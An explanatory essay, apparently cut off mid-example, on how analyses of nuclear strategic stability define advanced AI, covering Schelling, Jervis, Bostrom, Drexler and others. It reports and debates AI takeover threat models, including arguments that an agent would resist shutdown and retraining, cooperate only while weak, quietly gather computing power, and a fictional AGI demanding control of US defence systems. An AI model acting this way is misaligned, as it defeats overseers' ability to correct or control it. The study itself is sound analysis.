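# How advanced AI is defined in analyses of strategic stability

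## What strategic stability means, and why the definition of AI matters to it

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for an advantage in arms. American analysts developed the idea in the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building their first nuclear arsenals, and governments still use it to judge weapons and treaties. More recently, analysts have used it to ask how advanced AI, meaning AI capable enough to matter to the balance between great powers, would affect relations between nuclear-armed states. Their answers vary widely, partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Some picture a single machine that outthinks humanity, others a large stock of AI services under human direction, and others a technology like electricity that spreads unevenly through armies and economies.

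### Surviving a first strike

The theory of strategic stability grew out of concern that American bombers could be destroyed on the ground. As Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a collection of essays from the US Army War College, the United States in the early 1950s could deliver atomic bombs only by aircraft, and its war plans sent those aircraft forward to crowded bases within Soviet reach. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, calculated that 120 atomic bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers at the overseas bases. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union (428 to 25 in 1951), but this lead meant little if most of the bombers could be destroyed before takeoff. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on the part of the arsenal that would survive an attack, which provides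 what analysts call second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack.

Protecting the bombers would take years. In the meantime the Eisenhower administration planned to launch them as soon as it had good warning of a Soviet attack. By the end of the decade strategists had seen that a Soviet government with vulnerable forces of its own would have the same reason to launch early. (Gerson points out that the strategists had little if any evidence of how Soviet leaders thought, and assumed that the other side would reason as they did.) The economist Thomas Schelling took this argument furthest. He argued that the fear of a surprise attack could itself bring one on, because each side worries that the other will strike, knows that the other has the same worry, and so worries more.

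As an invented example, suppose a government puts the damage from an enemy first strike at 100, the damage from a war in which it strikes first at 40, and the damage from peace at zero. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability that the enemy is about to attack. Striking first looks better once that probability passes 40 per cent, and a few bad radar readings in a tense week might raise it that far. If both sides instead keep their missiles in submarines that nobody can find, striking first no longer disarms the enemy. The damage is then nearly the same either way, say 95 against 100, and the government would have to be 95 per cent sure of an attack before it gained by striking first. Each side can also estimate the other's threshold, which is why a secure force on one side calms the other.

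Schelling concluded, oddly, that a weapon that can only kill people is "good", because it gives nobody a reason to rush to attack, and that a weapon that can destroy the enemy's missiles is "bad". In his view, arsenals should therefore be protected and populations left exposed. Later strategists used the term mutual assured destruction (MAD) for the resulting standoff, in which each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, told senators he was pleased that the Soviets were building forces able to survive an American attack. But in 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had foreseen the stalemate, called it a period of "instability", and advised Eisenhower to stay out of it for as long as possible.

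Present-day definitions grew out of this history but differ in breadth. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START arms talks, observed that in its narrowest use "strategic stability" means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up their nuclear forces (arms-race stability). Others use the term for the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, or for peaceful relations in general. James Acton, in Colby and Gerson's volume, prefers a still narrower definition, which counts an incentive to use or build nuclear weapons only if it comes from fear of the other side's first use. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, adopts the narrow sense Warner described.

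### When power is about to shift

Acton's wording leaves out the motive for preventive war, which is prominent in writing on AI. A government may start a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, even though it does not expect to be attacked. This differs from pre-emption, in which a government strikes because it believes an enemy attack is already on its way.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that one reason the two sides might fight, despite the damage a war would do, is that they may be unable to commit themselves to keeping a bargain. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. Powell (2006) showed that the same basic mechanism is at work in preventive war.

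Suppose two states dispute a lasting prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever won. A state with a 60 per cent chance of winning today can expect 50 from fighting. If its chances will drop to 20 per cent next year, its rival could then expect 70 from a war, and so would leave it no more than 30. The rival might gladly promise now to leave it 50, but nothing would make the rival keep that promise once it had become stronger. The declining state therefore does better to fight now, when it can expect 50, than to wait and get at most 30.

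In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that if the United States or China thought the other was close to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), it might fear economic and military subjugation. Great powers with such fears have sometimes gone to war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also consider that a state might be tempted to fight to secure the gains from AI for itself. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) allow that AI may never enable the United States to change the balance of power dramatically, but think that rivals who believed it could might still take extreme preventive action.

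### The security dilemma and Jervis's four worlds

Fear of this kind can arise between states that want nothing from each other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of the security dilemma, in which the measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. For example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, even if Britain didn't intend to use it that way.

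Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether arming for defence looks different from arming for attack. These two factors give four possible worlds, and Jervis offers a nuclear example of each.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. Nuclear case: vulnerable missiles aimed at similar missiles. | The dilemma remains but is milder, and peaceful states can often find compatible policies. Nuclear case: land-based missiles that are hard to destroy. |
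| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, and peaceful states must watch for warning signs. Nuclear case: missile submarines facing very good submarine-hunters. | Doubly stable. Nuclear case: missile submarines that nobody can hunt down, and little belief in limited nuclear war. |

Small technical changes can move states from one cell to another. When each missile carries a single warhead, an attack on the enemy's silos may use up more missiles than it destroys. With several separately aimed warheads on each missile, the attacker may destroy more missiles than it uses, which is why Jervis thought such missiles could bring back the most dangerous world. Submarine-launched missiles have the opposite effect. They are poor weapons against other submarines, so one side can build more of them without obliging the other to respond, which removes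 an important cause of the arms race.

In analyses of strategic stability, a system that shields a population from retaliation, such as missile defence, counts as offensive because it frees its owner to attack. Any AI expected to make a country safe from nuclear weapons would be suspect for the same reason.

Jervis conceded that the scheme depends on what leaders believe. If they think that a larger stockpile wins confrontations, or that they can fight a limited nuclear war, even submarine missiles stop looking purely defensive. Mistaken beliefs can also do harm. Jervis thought that the weapons of the early twentieth century favoured defence, but Europe's leaders entered the crisis of 1914 convinced that they favoured offence. He also thought that ignorance sometimes helps, and that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if decision-makers had understood how strongly their exposed forces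 rewarded a first strike.

### Where the definition of AI comes in

AI's place in that table depends on how it is defined. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes AI that finds submarines by detecting faint disturbances in the water, and AI that runs swarms of decoys to hide them. On the question of telling attack from defence, Boulanin and colleagues call AI an umbrella term for many applications, which outsiders cannot verify as they can missiles. Software that reads satellite images can warn of an attack or pick the targets for one.

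Boulanin and colleagues wrote about narrow AI, meaning programs that each do a bounded task. They set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, because they thought it would probably remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. Six years later, Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) uses "advanced AI" to mean both AGI and superintelligence. Boulanin and colleagues expect AI to enter nuclear forces slowly and steadily, while Mazarr worries that superintelligence might provoke a war. These views don't contradict each other, because the first is about narrow AI and the second is about superintelligence.

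How people define AGI can change what they advise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND crisis exercise in which participants advised an imaginary US president. They first learned that China had launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then that an American company claimed to have already reached it. Participants had the same intelligence reports but disagreed about what AGI meant, and their definitions affected how much time they thought the government had to respond. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting lead took more seriously the options that would help American AI develop but might undermine stability with China. The exercise shows how advisers argue in a single scenario, but it doesn't show how governments would act.

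Advanced AI has no single correct definition, because people define it for different purposes. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and examines the purpose of each. Scientists define AI in order to build it, so they focus on its technical form and the research path that leads there. People who study its effects on society need a sociotechnical definition, one that includes its developers, users and uses. Regulators need a term precise enough for a developer or an inspector to tell what the law covers. Strategists are also mostly concerned with AI's effects on society, but they often borrow words such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" that describe a technical form, and then have to guess at the effects.

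Maas gives two reasons to take the borrowing seriously. First, the definition of "AI research" determines which measures analysts use to compare countries, and therefore which country seems to be ahead. That judgement can start or intensify a race. Second, a legal term can stop matching the danger it was meant to cover. The Outer Space Treaty banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. American export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second, which officials had to revise six times within a decade. An arms-control treaty on AI would run the same risk whatever term it used.

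### Dafoe's three perspectives

In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe uses "advanced AI" loosely, for systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2020, and describes three ways of looking at them that have proved useful for strategy.

From the superintelligence perspective, the danger is an AI agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, with abilities far beyond any human's. Such an agent might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let its holder dominate all rivals. Dafoe reasons that if this is the danger, people should focus on the few groups likely to build the agent, looking at their safety expertise, their culture, the pressure on them to cut corners in a race, and who would control the result.

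The ecology perspective describes a varied global population of AI systems instead of a single agent. Some of these systems are agents, and others are more like services or corporations. Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services fits this perspective because it replaces one general agent with many superhuman but narrow services. The third perspective, which Dafoe considers closest to that of most economists and policy analysts, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. On this view, even without an AI takeover, ordinary AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence through better sensors or cyberweapons.

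These two views widen the priorities. Dafoe gives the example of the combustion engine, which made strategic bombers and blitzkrieg possible. There was no single culprit to stop and no last moment at which to intervene. Structural risks like these call for people who understand nuclear command systems, trade and diplomacy as well as machine learning, and they make existing institutions more important. Dafoe recommends a broad portfolio of research rather than a choice between the perspectives, since a superintelligence would emerge into a world that ordinary AI had already changed.

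### Four claims inside the single-agent picture

Testing an argument against a whole perspective is imprecise, because each perspective combines several assumptions. The picture of a single superintelligent agent controlled by one state assumes at least four things about advanced AI: that it has lasting goals of its own (agency), that it is one system (unity), that it arrives at an identifiable point (threshold), and that only one state has it (sole possession).

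A technology can have some of these features without the others, as the atomic bomb did. The bomb had a threshold, the New Mexico test of July 1945, and the United States had sole possession for four years, but nobody thought the device had aims. Other countries could also detect when a state crossed the threshold. When the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, aircraft with paper filters picked up the radioactive traces. The Modern War Institute essay argues that the first superintelligence is unlikely to leave any such trace, and Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls the threshold to AGI unknown and perhaps unknowable. This makes timing difficult for any government that hopes to act just before a rival reaches it, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

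Other arguments do not need a threshold. In March 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported testimony to the US Senate by Jim Mitre of RAND, who warned that AGI might give the first mover a large advantage through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". A tool with no goals of its own could design such a weapon if its operators asked it to. A thousand separate programs could share the work, and they could improve so gradually that no one could name the day AGI arrived. The argument does require that one side alone has this capability for long enough to build and use the weapon. Evidence on how quickly rivals catch up is therefore directly relevant to Mitre's warning, but doubts about whether machines can have a will of their own are not.

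## Advanced AI as a single superintelligent agent

The idea of advanced AI as a single superintelligent agent goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a machine better than itself. Good had no doubt that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

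In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how Good's machine could come to rule the world. He argues that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. In his account, an AI roughly as capable as a person improves, increasingly through its own efforts, until it far surpasses any person. This happens too fast for rivals to keep up, so the AI gains a large enough lead to dominate the world. An AI with goals of its own would probably have reason to use that lead.

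### How self-improvement could run away

Bostrom models the growth of machine intelligence with a simple equation, which Katja Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for an online reading group on the book:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next.

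Whether growth then explodes depends on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose that all the effort comes from the system itself and that its intelligence first doubles in a year. If recalcitrance stays constant, every later doubling also takes a year, and after ten years the system is about a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling, the next doublings take six months, three months and so on, and in theory infinitely many fit into the first two years. If recalcitrance doubles each time, because the easy improvements have gone, the tenth doubling takes 512 years.

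Bostrom expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to hold steady or fall around human level, because a project with a working human-level AI could buy far more hardware for it or let it read the whole internet. Investors would also put in more money, which would increase the effort to improve the AI even before the AI does most of that work itself. He concludes that the step from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he doesn't exclude decades or longer.

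Grace wasn't persuaded. One objection in the discussion below her notes is that a project would probably have used up the cheap hardware and the contents of the internet before reaching human level, leaving little for a sudden jump afterwards. Developers of language models have trained them on vast amounts of text from the start. The crossover may also be further off than it sounds. In Grace's example, Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster. Google's own staff use it too, but if they spend 0.5 per cent of their time searching, the company saves only 0.05 per cent of its working time. The feedback becomes powerful only when a project's output makes up most of what it needs for the next improvement. An AI that writes excellent code may still have to wait for chips, electricity and experimental results. *Trust and Cooperation*, an article that discusses the intelligence explosion,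 also notes that resource shortages often slow exponential growth.

### From a lead to domination

A superintelligence upsets the balance of power only if rivals can't match it in time. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another. If the transition from human level to superintelligence takes a week, the leader finishes while its rival is still short of human level. If it takes 30 years, the rival is never far behind, and it can also copy the leader's work, spy on it and hire away its staff. A fast enough transition turns an ordinary lead into what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, under which such an advantage is enough for "complete world domination".

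In the discussion of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers of the book argued over historical parallels. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had used its first atomic bombs on Soviet cities and kept building more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. A third took up Bostrom's point that a government with even odds of world dominance or destruction would probably not take the gamble, but an AI with no aversion to risk might.

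Size is another difficulty. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in the same discussion that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became 1,000 times as productive. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

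Kokotajlo (2019) disagrees in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing from historical cases that a gradual rise could be enough to gain such an advantage. In the reading group, he defended the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, against the objection that disease and large numbers of local allies explained much of their success. He replied that an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and somehow be in charge when the war ended.

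According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a later chapter, Bostrom thinks that a patient, internally coordinated actor with no opponents could take over much of the accessible universe with only human-level intelligence. Having no opponents is a demanding condition, and extra intelligence matters here mainly as a way to meet it. In a world with several nuclear powers, the actor would first have to disarm them, outwit them or win them over.

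### Why an agent would want power

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues in two steps that a machine able to dominate the world might have a motive to try. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so nobody can assume that a superintelligence would be wise or kind. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would help achieve so many different final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

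An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to resist shutdown and retraining, because it will calculate more digits if it keeps running and keeps its goal. Faster algorithms, better technology and more computers would also help, and no number of digits would be enough. Bostrom argues that even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips might not limit the resources an agent seeks, because it could use more of them to keep checking that it had made 32. This argument assumes that the agent loses nothing it cares about by gathering more resources.

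An agent of this kind might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits. Bostrom warns that it would change its behaviour as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity. Fearon's commitment problem between states has the same structure, since the AI has reason to keep a bargain while it is weak, but nothing binds it once it is strong. Governments would therefore have to watch the AI as well as each other, and treat it as a strategic actor with its own interests and capabilities. Bostrom concedes that rival superintelligences would complicate his examples in ways nobody yet fully understands.

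Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the fullest structured case that such agents are a real danger. He argues that people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, but will find it much harder to give them the right objectives than to make them look good enough to deploy. He argues that some agents that only look good enough will seek power over humans, and that the problem could grow until humanity loses control altogether.

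In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the convergence thesis is too weak to show that advanced AI would disempower humanity. An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve many of its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument requires that many agents want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

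Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize part of the thesis mathematically in 2021. In their model, an agent moves among states that carry rewards, and shutdown is a state it cannot leave. As a simpler example, suppose an agent can either shut down or move freely among three other states, and someone assigns the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states at random. Shutdown gets the highest reward a quarter of the time, and otherwise a patient agent does better to stay on. Turner and colleagues proved that, across the possible rearrangements of the rewards, moves that keep more options open are best at least as often as moves that close them off.

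Thorstad replies that an actual agent acts on the rewards it has, and that counting rearrangements reveals little about which ones those are. His thought experiment, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in forever but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would now choose to enter. If that is right, engineers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. If it seems absurd, because a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Avoiding shutdown also doesn't imply that an agent wants to rule anyone.

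The thesis still has some support. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an agent with randomly selected desires would still be biased towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), reads critics such as Thorstad as showing that the claim that power is a convergent goal still lacked a satisfactory general formalisation. He offers one and concludes that the claim is at least partly true. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, take up a critic's comparison with nation-states, which want power but do not usually want it enough to seek anyone's extinction.

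Strategists have less reason than philosophers to find that comparison reassuring, because states that want only a moderate amount of power have fought many wars. An AI that resisted shutdown during a crisis, or quietly gathered computing power, could disrupt a government's plans even if it didn't want to rule the world.

### What the picture implies for states

If the first superintelligence brings world domination, coming second is worth very little. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* applies this reasoning to the United States and its allies. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage, and writes that the free world's survival is at stake in the race to AGI. A January 2026 essay for the Lowy Institute says that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense to its writer once they had learned the term "decisive strategic advantage".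 People in San Francisco, and only there, had insisted to the writer that Beijing wants Taiwan for its production of AI chips, although Beijing had wanted the island for about seventy years before anyone was talking about AI.

The same belief strengthens the motive for preventive war. In the invented example from the previous section, two states dispute a prize worth 100 and a war costs each of them 10. Once one state has a decisive advantage, its rival has no chance of winning, so the leader can expect 90 from fighting and will leave the rival no more than 10. If the rival has a 25 per cent chance of winning today, it can expect 15 from a war, so it does better to attack now, even though it will probably lose. A war between nuclear powers would cost far more than 10, which is one reason why proposals such as MAIM turn to sabotage instead. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns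 that if nuclear-armed states came to see an AI takeover as credible and imminent, that expectation would itself be an existential risk. They might start a war even if they were wrong about the AI.

Governments would also want control of the few projects that could build superintelligence first. They could seize these projects, guard them against spies, or merge them with a rival's under joint supervision. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), a Marine Corps University Press article, opens with a fictional scenario in which the US government seizes OpenAI's AGI and China builds its own, partly through theft. The American AGI asks for control of all US defence systems, saying that only it can stop the Chinese one. Within 12 hours of the American AGI taking control, the Chinese AGI judges an attack to be almost certain and responds. The two destroy each other and nearly all advanced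 technology.

Zweibelson offers this fictional scenario as a provocation. But it drops the assumption that only one side has advanced AI, while still treating the AI as an agent. It therefore describes Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, with machines in place of governments.

The single-agent picture can also support an argument against racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race also make a race extremely dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), however, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who would die without it, and finds that for people now alive even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A government that agreed with him would have a reason to hurry even without rivals.

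### Advantage without agency

Like Mitre's wonder weapon, a system with no goals of its own could provide a decisive advantage. For example, software that only answers engineering questions could tell its owner how to track every enemy submarine, shoot down nearly every missile and get into the enemy's command networks. If the owner then built what the answers described, the enemy would lose its second-strike capability. The underlying claim, as stated in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, is that it is possible to develop an AI technology that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, assumes that an intelligence without anything like a goal is either irrelevant or a resource for some agent that has one. In this example, that agent would be a government.

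In practice, too, an AI system can be intelligent without having goals. As Bengio and colleagues explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A language model trained only to model human text is not goal-directed, though developers typically give it goals through further training. Companies have commercial reasons to do this, but a military that wanted only weapon designs might not need a model with goals.

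The military argument requires that only one side have the engineering software. If both sides have it, each can work on countermeasures to whatever the other is building, and neither can count on staying ahead. To justify racing a rival or attacking before the rival succeeds, the argument also requires a threshold, because without one a government could not say which advance it had to reach first or prevent.

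The argument about losing control depends on the AI being an agent, much more than on only one actor having it. An AI that seeks power is dangerous whoever built it, and five such AIs in five countries could be worse than one. The danger could also emerge gradually, although a sudden jump in capability would leave less time to notice it.

These two arguments also rest on opposite assumptions about whether the AI will obey. The state that wins the race gains an advantage only if the AI does what the state wants. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* argues that the superintelligent agents now under development "would absorb power, not grant it". If this is right, the winning state has no decisive advantage, and its rivals have even more to fear from its success than they thought. If the AI is obedient, the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. Tom Davidson, an AI governance analyst,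 makes this point about domestic politics in an interview with ECPS, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, warning that advanced systems could concentrate political, corporate and military power to an unprecedented degree.

### Defining the danger by strategic skill

General intelligence may be the wrong thing to measure. *Trust and Cooperation* observes that in many accounts of AI catastrophe the threat comes from "super-power" rather than superintelligence, as when people put a system well below human intelligence in charge of nuclear weapons. An online essay, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman agents", which it defines as AI agents better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Such action takes the skills of world-class chief executives, military officers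 and statesmen: predicting what people and organisations will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and carrying out plans over several years as circumstances change.

By this measure, an AI could be dangerous well before it reached AGI. It wouldn't matter if the AI couldn't physically solve a Rubik's Cube, since it could pay or persuade a person to do it. The measure also includes resources, so an agent with a brilliant strategic mind is not strategically superhuman if it is confined to a laptop with no money or contacts. The essay would count humanity as having lost on the day someone creates a strategically superhuman agent whose goals are incompatible with human interests and whose capabilities nobody can limit.

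One commenter objected that the standard will rise with the technology, because the best human groups will have AI tools of their own, so AI might never meet it. The author accepted that people could in principle stay ahead, but expected AI systems to be able to copy many of the methods that made people stronger. Another commenter doubted that even the most capable human groups are very powerful without large resources. The author also admits that the concept is as vague as AGI, but it helps analysts of strategic stability by comparing an AI directly with governments and general staffs, the actors it would have to outmanoeuvre.

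*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, goes further and replaces AGI with "power-intelligence". The usual concept of AGI leaves out how other agents might affect what an AI can do and how it behaves. The article's simple formal model assesses an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar multi-agent environments. In an invented example, two AIs face ten versions of an international crisis, which differ in who is allied with whom and who controls the communications. One AI gets its way completely in one version and has no effect in the other nine. The other shifts the outcome somewhat in all ten. The first AI would look formidable if it were tested only in its best version, but the second would keep some influence if circumstances changed.

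In the article's sense, an AI is dangerous only if it has power-intelligence and is also in relationships that might give it an incentive to harm others. The article examines competition, dependence and complementarity among agents. An AI that depends on a country's engineers to keep its data centres running has a reason not to harm them, but it may lose that reason once robots can do the work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives further reasons to consider the whole setting. It describes how interacting systems can fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and it lists "emergent agency" as a risk factor, which suggests that agency might arise from a group of systems as well as from a single one.

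Under this definition, two identical copies of an AI could differ in how dangerous they are. One might run a ministry's logistics under close supervision, while the other advised an isolated leader who relied on it for everything. An inspector who examined only the software could not tell which copy was more dangerous.

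## Advanced AI as a broad set of services

Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom then directed. He proposes to start the study of advanced AI from how people produce it, what tasks it performs and what it lets them do. He thinks the debate about superintelligence began with the wrong picture. In his view, people imagine advanced AI as a mind because human minds are the only high-level intelligence they know.

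In this view, AI is a growing stock of services, such as translating text, recognising faces or designing aircraft parts. Each service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler calls the full range comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He thinks these services could eventually outperform people at every task, including AI research, even if none had lasting goals or was in charge of the others. He therefore rejects the agency and unity assumed in the single-agent picture, but accepts that progress could be explosively fast and that one side could gain a large military lead.

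### Improvement without a self-improving machine

I. J. Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine. Drexler agrees that AI could set off an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't think this requires such a machine. He reasons that if advances in AI can gradually automate all human tasks, they can also automate AI research, since the parts of it that people still do are human tasks. The premise is bold, but anyone who expects superintelligence already accepts most of it.

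AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as devising training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. One program can search for better network designs while another tests them, and engineers can use the results to build the next set of tools. As the tools take over more of the work, each generation can arrive sooner. Bostrom's equation for the growth of machine intelligence still applies, but its effort term covers the work of a whole laboratory or industry, and no program has to rewrite itself.

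Drexler thinks building one agent to do all of this would be harder than building separate tools, because its builders would also have to combine the tools' abilities into a single system that ran itself. He expects advanced AI research to produce powerful agents, but he doesn't think they are necessary for doing the research.

He also thinks people could supervise fast research without slowing it down. Basic research yields algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world until someone builds them into an application. People could set the research goals and monitor the results without approving every step, and monitor applications most closely. He doesn't work out how they would monitor the results, which is a serious gap because supervisors might struggle to understand results that arrived faster than they could read them.

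### General ability from bounded tasks

Drexler thinks the word "intelligence" covers two different things, the ability to learn and the ability to perform tasks. He writes in *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. An expert with amnesia might solve hard problems and learn nothing from them. AI developers routinely separate the two abilities when they train a model and then release a fixed version. A system can therefore be superhumanly good at its job without changing itself as it works.

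A collection of such systems can still acquire new abilities. Suppose a coastguard asks for software to forecast sea ice. One AI service asks the coastguard what it needs, others design and train a forecasting model, and others test it. The collection can now forecast sea ice, even though the systems that built the model can't. Drexler treats developing new services as a service itself, which makes the collection general. He says that "comprehensive" in CAIS means in effect the same as "general" in AGI. A critic who thinks an AGI agent could do more has to name a service that developers couldn't build.

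Drexler's main example of a safe service is translation. An excellent translation program might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends once it has translated the sentence, so it gains nothing by resisting shutdown or acquiring more computers. Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the instrumental convergence thesis. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, then a superhuman intelligence can have a goal that takes two seconds to complete. He adds that strong optimisation keeps a system on its task, because doing anything else wastes resources.

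Drexler's argument depends on a service having a deadline and a budget, and on its developers counting any extra computing as a cost. A goal that looks bounded is not enough, because Bostrom's agent has one and still keeps checking its 32 paperclips. The argument is weaker for tasks that nobody can easily cap, such as making as much money as possible, and Drexler concedes that AI systems with such goals would be particularly hard to deal with.

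### Implementation capacity

In essays published since 2024, Drexler applies the services model to rivalry between great powers. In a note to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he defines "advanced AI" as a comprehensive range of highly effective AI services, or superintelligence considered as a resource that people can steer. He writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that this resource gives its owners implementation capacity, which is the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale.

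Advanced AI, defined as a broad set of services, covers much more than invention. Suppose that a new air-defence system takes ten years: two for design, three for development, four for production and one for deployment. An AI that could design it instantly would still leave eight years of work. If AI made every stage five times as fast, the whole programme would take two years, and the government could start correcting any mistakes in the third.

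Drexler expects AI to speed up all the stages, and to get round many bottlenecks by breaking jobs into parts that AI can do or by replacing whole processes. He thinks states might transform their military forces within years instead of decades, and possibly within months. These are his boldest claims, and he does little in his essays to quantify them. Mines, factories and legislatures may not speed up as much as software. Some of his longer-term expectations also depend on manufacturing with atomic precision, which he admits people don't currently find credible.

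If implementation capacity is what counts, comparing countries by their best AI models could be misleading. A country with slightly weaker models but much better factories might field new weapons and defences sooner. Drexler hopes that rivals would use this capacity for defensive stability, in which verified defences make attack pointless. He hopes structured transparency would help by letting inspectors check agreed facts without seeing other secrets.

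### Dividing the work: a missile-warning network

Drexler proposes keeping control of so much capability by organising AI systems much as people already run large projects. Planners propose alternatives, leaders choose among them, separate units carry out limited tasks, and monitors report problems so that the leaders can revise the plan. People have sent spacecraft to the Moon this way, though no single person understood every part. In Drexler's version, competing AI systems draw up plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans, with AI advisers pointing out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with set budgets and limited authority, and other systems review the results.

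Suppose a government wants a new network to warn it of missile attacks. It asks three AI systems from different developers for plans. The first proposes a few large satellites that detect the heat of a launch, the second proposes hundreds of small ones, and the third combines satellites with ground radars. Each system also checks the other two plans for faults. One system finds that the third plan would send data from the satellites and the radars through the same software, so a single bug could make both report an attack that wasn't happening.

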